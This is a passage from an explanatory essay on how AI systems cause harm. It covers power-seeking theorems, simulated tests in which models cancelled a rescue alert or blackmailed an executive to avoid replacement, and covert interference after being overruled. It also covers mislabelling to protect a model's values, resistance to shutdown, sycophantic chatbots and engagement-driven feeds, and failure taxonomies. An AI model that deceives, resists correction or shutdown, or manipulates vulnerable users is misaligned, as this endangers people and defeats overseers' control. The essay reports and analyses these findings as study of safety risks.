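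Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simplified case conveys the idea. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between $k$ others. If every outcome gets a random reward from the same distribution, shutdown is the best choice only when it happens to get the highest of the $k+1$ rewards, so

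$$P(\text{staying on is optimal})=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With three other outcomes the probability is 75%, and with 99 others it is 99%. The theorems extend this counting to environments with suitable symmetries, where most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

These theorems are about optimal policies, which training rarely finds, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) shows that similar results hold for many ways of making decisions that fall short of optimal. This makes the result broader but also less ominous, because a system can tend to stay on without any drive for self-preservation. In the simplified case, a system that picked one of the $k+1$ outcomes uniformly at random would also stay on with probability $k/(k+1)$.

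The use of random rewards is a bigger weakness, because developers choose rewards on purpose. A developer who heavily rewards accepting shutdown has chosen one of the unusual rewards under which the system should accept it. The best reply to this objection is the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent learned a different goal even though the reward was correct.

But CoinRun also supports a different objection, which Turner himself raised in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, but the trained system need not seek reward, so a theorem about which policy is best for a given reward doesn't establish what the system will pursue. The argument's four steps still apply to whichever goal the system did learn, but its defenders then have to show that the system plans ahead for this goal and understands that shutdown would interrupt it. The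 CoinRun experiments provide no evidence of either.

Convergence may also be narrower than Omohundro and Bostrom claimed. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational choice favours preserving those desires, keeping later choices open and leaving less to chance, but found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. A system may also have little reason to stay on. For example, a dispatcher whose goal ends with its shift gains nothing by running afterwards.

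The argument seems sound as a warning about capable planners with long-lasting goals, but it doesn't show that they would kill. Killing would serve such a goal only if a particular person was an obstacle to it, the system could affect whether that person lived, and no easier option would work. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a simulation in which all three conditions held.

### The executive in the server room

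Anthropic's 2025 study tested 16 language models as agents in fictional companies for *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent turns against its own organisation to reach a goal or avoid replacement. Willison describes the most extreme test in *Agentic Misalignment*. The model was told to promote American interests, and it learned that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert was about to go to the emergency services, but the model could cancel it. A message warned that cancelling the alert might affect the safety of anyone inside.

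Anthropic ran the test 100 times on each model:

| Model | Runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% |

The average is 59%. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs when they had no reason to want the executive dead, so the conflict must have raised the rate for the ten models in the table. But the table therefore omits models that cancel rescues for no reason, which would also be dangerous in a control room.

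Salib (2025) notes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that an earlier experiment told models that only their goal mattered, while a later one never told them how to rank their goal against other concerns. An instruction to promote American interests justifies letting a man die only if his life has no value. A human assistant would assume that his life has value, and the models' safety training should have led them to act on the same assumption.

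In a related test, the model could blackmail the executive over an affair, and explicit prohibitions made this less common but didn't eliminate it. VentureBeat reports that the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers added instructions such as "Do not jeopardize human safety". The test didn't measure how much these instructions would reduce lethal choices.

Willison calls the lethal scenario particularly contrived, and Anthropic labelled it highly unrealistic. The researchers deliberately left models no ethical way to achieve their goals. They also acknowledged that placing so many important facts together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because the story seems to include it for a reason. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often this would happen in a real company. Salib replies that systems will often have to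 choose between accepting replacement and harming people. Companies do replace models regularly, but few of those models control a rescue service, and most could object without harming anyone, for example by email.

The evidence on blackmail gives reason to doubt that the models cancelled the alert because they recognised the scenario as fiction. According to VentureBeat, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scene was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The model sorted these runs itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more direct experiment on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising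 tests had hidden some misconduct, but the model still refrained from blackmail in most runs.

### What later models did

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. An accompanying technical post of the same title (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a probable explanation for the earlier blackmail. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no practice in using tools on a user's behalf. When given tools and put in a dramatic situation, the models seem to have acted the way they had learned from ordinary text that an AI in such a story behaves. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

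This looks like distribution shift from chatting to acting. It also weakens the case that the models reasoned from a goal to its logical consequences. If they had, stories should have made little difference, but training on documents about Claude's intended character together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. A system that imitates a murderous computer from a novel could still kill someone, but the fix is different because the developer has to change which character the system imitates.

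Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests, but its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. The three tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They didn't include the executive in the server room, so a perfect score on blackmail doesn't prove that a newer model would let the alert go through. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations that their tests don't cover.

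Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations using models from six companies. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an AI experiment and its team had overruled it. The model interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered openly.

Another experiment tested something close to the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. Models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, but in only 3.3% when told that they would train against the opposite label. The transcripts were the same, so the expected effect on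 future models must have changed the answers. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% in the first condition, but the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

There is also some evidence of resistance to shutdown. In one simulation, an agent instructed to accept shutdown gracefully instead tried to preserve its records and concealed part of this from its operator. This is a single case from a search for bad behaviour, and nobody in the simulated scenario came to harm. Lynch and colleagues warn that all their rates depend on which models they used to develop each scenario, and 20 runs are too few to rank models. The results justify keeping a shutdown control where the system can't reach it, but they don't show how often a deployed system would resist.

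### Failures that serve no goal

Everything in this section so far treats a harmful system as if it were steadily pursuing something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far that is true. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

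Bias is the error that a model makes consistently, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal. Variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. An incoherence of 0 means that a model's errors are fully consistent, and 1 means that they have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer attempts at the same question were also substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect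 future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The same measure also applies to the scenario with the executive in the server room. If a cancelled alert counts as 1 and the right decision as 0, a model that cancels in a share $p$ of runs has a squared error of $p$, a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, so its incoherence is $1-p$. That gives 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in almost every run, in a scenario built to produce that failure, whereas most of Sonnet 4's error came from inconsistency.

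In one of the runs in which GPT-4.5 cancelled the alert, it wrote that this was a "clear strategic necessity". That reasoning is valid if keeping an AI that serves American interests is all that matters. But the model let the alert go through in the other 93% of runs, where it had the same goal and the same facts, so the reasoning can't explain why it acted differently. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its action. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 of 100 runs, and almost never without the conflict, so it is more reasonable to say that it acted for a purpose. Even then, the decision was logical only if the executive's life didn't count.

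The findings on incoherence are less reassuring about flawed objectives. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear right answer, where they believed the training objective was not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink. The dispatcher that abandons rural patients for a better score is one such case.

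An examiner can find out which kind of failure caused a death by replaying the situation many times and then changing the goal or removing the conflict. The kind of failure affects the repair. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. If an ambulance service had ten copies of its dispatcher vote on every call, that would protect patients from occasional random routing errors, but if all ten copies had learned to follow the traffic, they would still choose the bypass.

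## Systems rewarded for attention or approval

Suppose the ambulance service also runs a chat assistant for people who aren't sure whether they need an ambulance, and trains it on the ratings they give when the chat ends. A man with a tight chest hopes to hear that he has indigestion. Out of 100 people like him, 60 give a thumbs-up if the assistant sends them to hospital, and 90 do if it tells them to rest at home. Two of the 100 are having heart attacks, but they have already rated the chat, so their ratings stay the same even if they die that night. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards telling people to rest at home.

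The assistant can raise its score by changing what a person believes, because the person it advises also supplies the reward, whereas the dispatcher could raise its score only by changing what happened to ambulances or records. The belief doesn't have to be true for the person to give a good rating. Systems that recommend posts or videos have a similar objective, but their reward usually comes from clicks, likes or time spent, so they can raise it by changing someone's mood as well as their beliefs.

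### How a feed learns what holds attention

The training of a typical recommender runs in a loop:

1. The platform records what each user saw and how they reacted, for instance by liking a post or watching a video to the end.
2. An algorithm trains a model on these records to predict how any user will react to any post.
3. When someone opens the app, the model scores a large number of posts, and the app shows the ones with the highest scores.
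4. The user reacts to those posts, and the platform adds the reactions to its records and trains the model again.

The score in the third step is often a weighted sum,

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k(u,i),$$

where $\hat p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ will react to post $i$ in way $k$ (a like, a share, a full viewing) and $w_k$ is how much the platform values that reaction. The user's health is not in the sum unless somebody puts it there.

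If a depressed teenager looks longer at posts about hopelessness than at posts about the theatre, a model that accurately predicts her attention will show her more posts about hopelessness. At first, this only exploits an interest she already had. But she then reacts to a feed the model has changed, and if the posts deepen her depression, she may look at such posts for even longer. The model's score would then rise because she had become more ill, even though it had only ever predicted what she would look at next.

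### What the coroner found about Molly Russell

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in London in November 2017. A coroner heard evidence about what online platforms had shown her. Walker's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* records the formal conclusion that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content".

Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which the platforms selected without her asking. Some of the material romanticised self-harm or discouraged people from talking to anyone who might help. He thought it likely that this material had affected her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

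The inquest also heard that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide (Malay Mail, 2023). That is 13% of the total, or about 12 posts a day. The figure counts posts she reacted to, the kind of record a feed learns from, so it doesn't show how many the algorithm showed her without her looking for them. A Meta executive told the inquest she believed that posts the family considered encouragement to suicide had been safe, while a Pinterest executive accepted that his site was "not safe" when Molly used it, according to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*.

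Walker's finding that the content contributed to her death is strong evidence that it did harm. But he did not find that she would have lived with a different feed, which the test of cause described earlier would require. In his report, he lists the use of algorithms among his concerns but doesn't set out what they had learned to maximise. Several of his other concerns, such as the lack of age checks and of any separation between adults and children, would also apply to a platform that showed posts in date order.

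American courts came close to examining the objective in August 2026, when several states took Meta to trial for allegedly designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days into the trial and admitted no wrongdoing, so the trial produced no finding on the claims. The settlement terms still affect the objective. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta will limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, hide the likes on their posts and offer them a feed that no algorithm personalises. If Meta gave that feed to a random half of teenagers, instead of to those who ask for it, researchers could find out how personalisation affects them.

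### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

The same problem arose in chatbots in a different way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a language model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much weight to give each signal.

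In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with people and flattered them too much. OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy could appear suddenly in this way, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. A developer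 who raised the weight of user ratings in small steps might see little change in the model's answers until the weight passed 37.5%.

How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery is less certain than retellings often suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't report training the same model with and without the ratings, a comparison that would have shown how much of the flattery came from them.

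The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave that more weight. One measure in such trials is the thumbs-up, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, so the trial could not be relied on to catch flattery that users liked.

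OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Learning whom to mislead

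An experiment published five months before the update had shown that this kind of training could go much further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They trained the model on those ratings, ran new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

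The conversations were of four kinds, and the model learned to behave badly in all of them:

| Conversation | How approval could be won | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence talks to a therapy bot | The user likes support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | The user dislikes hearing about the error | To claim that it had made the booking |
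| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user enjoys it, then rates the rest of the chat higher | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | The user likes agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

The therapy bot was rewarded for agreeing with a wish the user already had, but in the third kind of conversation the model was rewarded for changing what the user did next, which is closer to manipulation. Williams and colleagues call this feedback unrealistic, since people don't reliably enjoy harmful things the first time they try them. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although almost all of the model's answers were unproblematic at the start. It also appeared in other models, including one about three times as large.

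At first every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which isn't realistic for therapy. So the researchers made most users reward good advice and left a minority who would reward harmful encouragement. When that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to pick them out from descriptions of their character and encouraged the harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the bot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. Treating the two groups differently earned the model the highest score from both, so it learned to do this without being instructed to look for vulnerable people.

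Tests before release can miss this behaviour. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. A tester who writes questions in the voice of a typical user won't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many real users are vulnerable. Still, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and 2% of them would have been 10 million people.

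Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided what those users would reward, so their experiment shows what training does with such feedback but not how often real people give it. Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Real people therefore do reward agreement that changes their minds for the worse, at least in quarrels, though nobody in these experiments was in danger.

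### What families allege and companies answer

In spring 2025, Tuovinen found two cases in which people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had driven someone to suicide. By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The rise shows that many more families blame chatbots, but it doesn't prove that there were many more deaths. A complaint also includes only what one side selected from conversations that may run to thousands of messages.

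The best-known case against another company concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who talked to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for creating and chatting with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in 2024 after he died by suicide. She alleges that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he wrote about suicide. The company says it takes safety seriously, and it has introduced limits for minors. In 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several suits by families in Florida and other states, and in October the company filed for bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the harm alleged in the suits.

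Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They say that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts, and they have produced chat logs. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues in a filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that to the extent anything "caused" the death, it was his misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't explain his death. If approval training contributed, it did so in a version of the model that OpenAI regarded as normal.

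The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to come off her medication, told her to keep it from her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test. According to the complaint, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, she died in February 2026 and the medical examiner recorded a sudden death from epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app the day after she died. The company had not yet answered in court. If the allegations are true, the case fits the mechanism unusually well, because praise for a decision she already favoured would probably have pleased her more than a warning.

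In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Geo News noted at the time that the allegations had not been proven in court. In late November, OpenAI was still asking a federal judge to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

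The states and some of the families claim that OpenAI chose flattery because it kept people using the product. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 supports the weaker claim that it trained on approval, had discussed the risk of sycophancy and didn't measure it before launch. A model trained that way would flatter people whatever the company's motive.

### Would they have died anyway?

Some people who use a chatbot every week will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect. The World Health Organization's estimates imply about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year worldwide. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year, and many of them would have left behind conversations about despair. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That could be because people who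 are already at risk turn to a chatbot that is available at any hour. Existing risks also complicate the evidence about social media. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in one group of cases about teenagers' mental health have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged violence in the teenagers' homes.

Some families try to rule out other causes. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, and that investigators named his long philosophical conversations with ChatGPT as a contributing factor (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). If true, this makes the chatbot a more plausible cause, but mental illness in teenagers can go unnoticed, and an interest in bleak philosophy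 can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause.

Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. These students had chosen to use the app and were judging its effect on themselves, so the survey has the same weakness as the lawsuits, though it points to the opposite conclusion. It can't include users who have died, just as the lawsuits can't include people who are still alive because of a conversation with a chatbot.

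Conversation logs can still help show whether the training objective contributed to a harmful reply. A developer could take the reply that a person received in a crisis, write a more careful one, and score both with the reward signals used in training. If the harmful reply scores higher, the objective favoured it. The developer could also train a version without the approval signal and replay the conversation up to that point many times to see whether the harmful reply still appears. These tests would show how the objective affected the chatbot's words, but not what the person would have done after reading a different reply.

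A randomised trial could test whether training a model on user approval increases deaths across groups of people, though not whether it caused any one death. The company would randomly assign users to a model trained with the approval signal or one trained without it, then compare deaths in the two groups. At a base rate of 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, detecting a 50% increase would take about 870,000 people in each group for a year, and detecting a 10% increase would take about 18 million (for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level). Few medical researchers could run a trial that large, but large platforms could. OpenAI already gives new models to some users and not others before launch, but it measures ratings and usage rather than health.

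Nobody would run the trial in exactly this form, for good reasons. It would be unethical to give people a model the company suspects is dangerous, and linking chat accounts to death records would alarm users who had told the chatbot things they hadn't told anyone else. A company could avoid the ethical objection by releasing a model it believes is safer to randomly chosen groups of users in stages, and comparing them with users still waiting for it. It could also ask volunteers about suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than deaths, so the trial could be far smaller.

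Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, a trial would have to randomise the amount of use.

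### Changing the training

Adding more safety training did little to fix the problem in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapy bot still encouraged vulnerable users. Its scores on the standard safety tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the added training had worked.

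Removing bad conversations from the training data worked better. The researchers had another language model read each conversation and discard those in which the chatbot's behaviour looked harmful, whatever the user thought of it. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter removed the lies it could detect, but the chatbot was still rewarded for avoiding bad news. A medical chatbot with the same training might stop falsely telling patients that they are well and start changing the subject.

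OpenAI's remedies in 2025 were mostly about testing. It restored the older model, added measurements of sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials go well. It also trained a newer model, GPT-5, further with advice from mental health clinicians. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers from this model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. However, OpenAI selected the conversations, and the figure measures the answers rather than what happened to people. In August 2026 it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states that sued in October say this doesn't make ChatGPT safe enough, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media has questioned whether the protections work as intended, according to Outlook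 India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

Dropping users' ratings altogether would have drawbacks. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and a chatbot that lectures people in distress may drive them away before it can help. Paid raters are one alternative. They can be flattered too, but a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can't learn to single out the gullible ones. The ambulance service could keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for questions about opening hours, and have clinicians who know how each case turned out rate the chats about chest pain.

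## Choosing a way to classify the failure

Suppose the ambulance service's examiner has worked out why the invented dispatcher left a rural patient waiting until he died, and now has to classify the case. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published many sets of categories, and depending on which set the service uses, this death could be classified as reward hacking, misalignment or wilful indifference.

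People classify failures for at least four reasons. Someone looking for hazards before release needs categories that bring unfamiliar failures to mind. Overlapping categories do little harm there, but a missing one could lead to deaths. An accident investigator needs to record several causes at once and say how certain each one is. A research director wants to group failures that the same kind of work could solve, even if they look nothing alike. A regulator needs categories that two inspectors would apply consistently, using evidence they can get.

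Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) argues that a classification of risks should reveal new risks or suggest useful interventions. Covering every possible case isn't enough. *TASRA* points out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case without being useful.

### Where the error entered

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the point in the design process at which something went wrong. Their five research problems fall into three groups, which they illustrate with a robot that cleans offices:

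| What went wrong | Research problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one |
| The right objective costs too much to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can rarely ask who owns things |
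| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office |

This classification works well for planning research, because each problem needs a different kind of experiment. It is less precise for classifying deaths, because goal misgeneralisation has no heading of its own, and the nearest one, distributional shift, also covers systems that lose their skill. In the flooded city, a dispatcher that follows the traffic into the hills and one that sends crews into deep water would both be classified as distributional shift, although they need different fixes.

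DeepMind, Google's AI research company, proposed a shorter list in 2018. According to the announcement *new deepmind ai safety research blog*, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. Robustness means the system keeps working when conditions change or someone interferes, and assurance means people can monitor and control it in use.

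A lack of assurance rarely causes deaths by itself, but it lets another fault keep causing them. The dispatcher has a faulty specification, and it also lacks assurance because nobody counted the very long waits. Nearly every death could be classified as an assurance failure, since somebody could usually have noticed the problem sooner. This category is therefore more useful for deciding what monitoring to add than for explaining what happened.

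The DeepMind scheme also contrasts the ideal specification, which is what people wanted, with the *revealed specification*, which is what the system's behaviour suggests it was built to do. The safety researcher Rob Alexander remarked on an engineering mailing list that this gap also occurs outside machine learning, and even outside software (Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*). It had already occurred in England's ambulance services, where managers met the 8-minute target by sending bikes.

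*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue for Microsoft, lists 11 kinds of intentional failure, caused by attacks, and six kinds of unintended failure. An examiner should rule out the intentional kinds first, because the effects of an attack can look like those of a bad objective. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers added false records to the data for a system that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. When 8% of the records were false, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

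The six unintended failures are reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift, natural adversarial examples (ordinary inputs that happen to fool the system), common corruptions such as tilted or noisy images, and incomplete testing. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintended failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That definition fits the dispatcher exactly, but not some of the six failures they list. A program that misreads a tilted X-ray, for example, is wrong by its own measure, so its output isn't formally correct. Incomplete testing is a reason nobody found a failure earlier, so it can accompany any of the other five.

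The catalogue's strength is that it was tried out with the people who would use it, in teams across Microsoft and at 23 outside partners. During this work, developers and lawyers kept mistaking the new failures for familiar ones such as data theft. The catalogue therefore records whether each kind of attack involves breaking into anything in the traditional sense. Seven of the 11 do not, which matters to lawyers because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access.

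### Who was responsible, and whether anyone meant harm

*TASRA* sorts by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant it. It borrows the logic of *fault tree analysis*, in which engineers start from the outcome they want to avoid and split it into conditions that between them cover every possibility. The result is six types. The scheme is for harm to whole societies, so a single death falls outside it, but an examiner can ask the same questions about the ambulance service:

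| Type | An invented version |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Several services' dispatchers interact, and nobody is in charge of the result |
| Bigger than expected | A tool for one district spreads across the country before anyone has tested it there |
| Worse than expected | The designers wanted to save lives and didn't foresee the rural deaths |
| Wilful indifference | Analysts warned the managers, who kept the software because its score was good |
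| Criminal weaponisation | A criminal alters the software to keep ambulances away from a victim |
| State weaponisation | A hostile government does the same to a whole city |

The software, the objective and the death can all be identical in the third and fourth rows, so an examiner has to tell them apart by reading emails and meeting minutes instead of the system's logs. Even the emails and minutes may not be enough. In one of the fictional stories in *TASRA*, employees complain that nobody has checked whether their company's automated testing benefits its users. An outside auditor then finds no conclusive evidence, because the testing system is too opaque to analyse.

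Shah and colleagues at DeepMind group risks by the kind of remedy they need. Besides misuse, their categories are *misalignment*, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend; *mistakes*, in which the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm; and *structural risks*, which arise when many people, organisations or systems interact and changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm. They say that these categories overlap and leave gaps.

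In this paper, "knowingly" has a very broad meaning that does not require a mind. A system is misaligned if it does harm for an *intrinsic reason* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor inside the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it could not put the factor into words. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the surroundings. The paper's example is a system that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral. The dispatcher abandons rural patients because of its reward, so it is misaligned by this definition, even though it has no concept of a patient.

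The distinction matters for testing. According to Shah and colleagues, testers can assess misalignment on given inputs by examining the system alone, but to rule out misuse, mistakes and structural risks they have to look at how people use it. For example, testers in a laboratory could find out that the dispatcher gives up on late calls, but not that the ambulance service's maps leave out a new housing estate.

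Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of most of their paper because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent nearly all the severe ones. That may be right for harm to humanity as a whole, which is their subject, but it would be a poor reason to neglect mistakes that could kill one person at a time.

### Failures between systems

Most of these schemes focus on one system at a time. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists five failures that need at least two:

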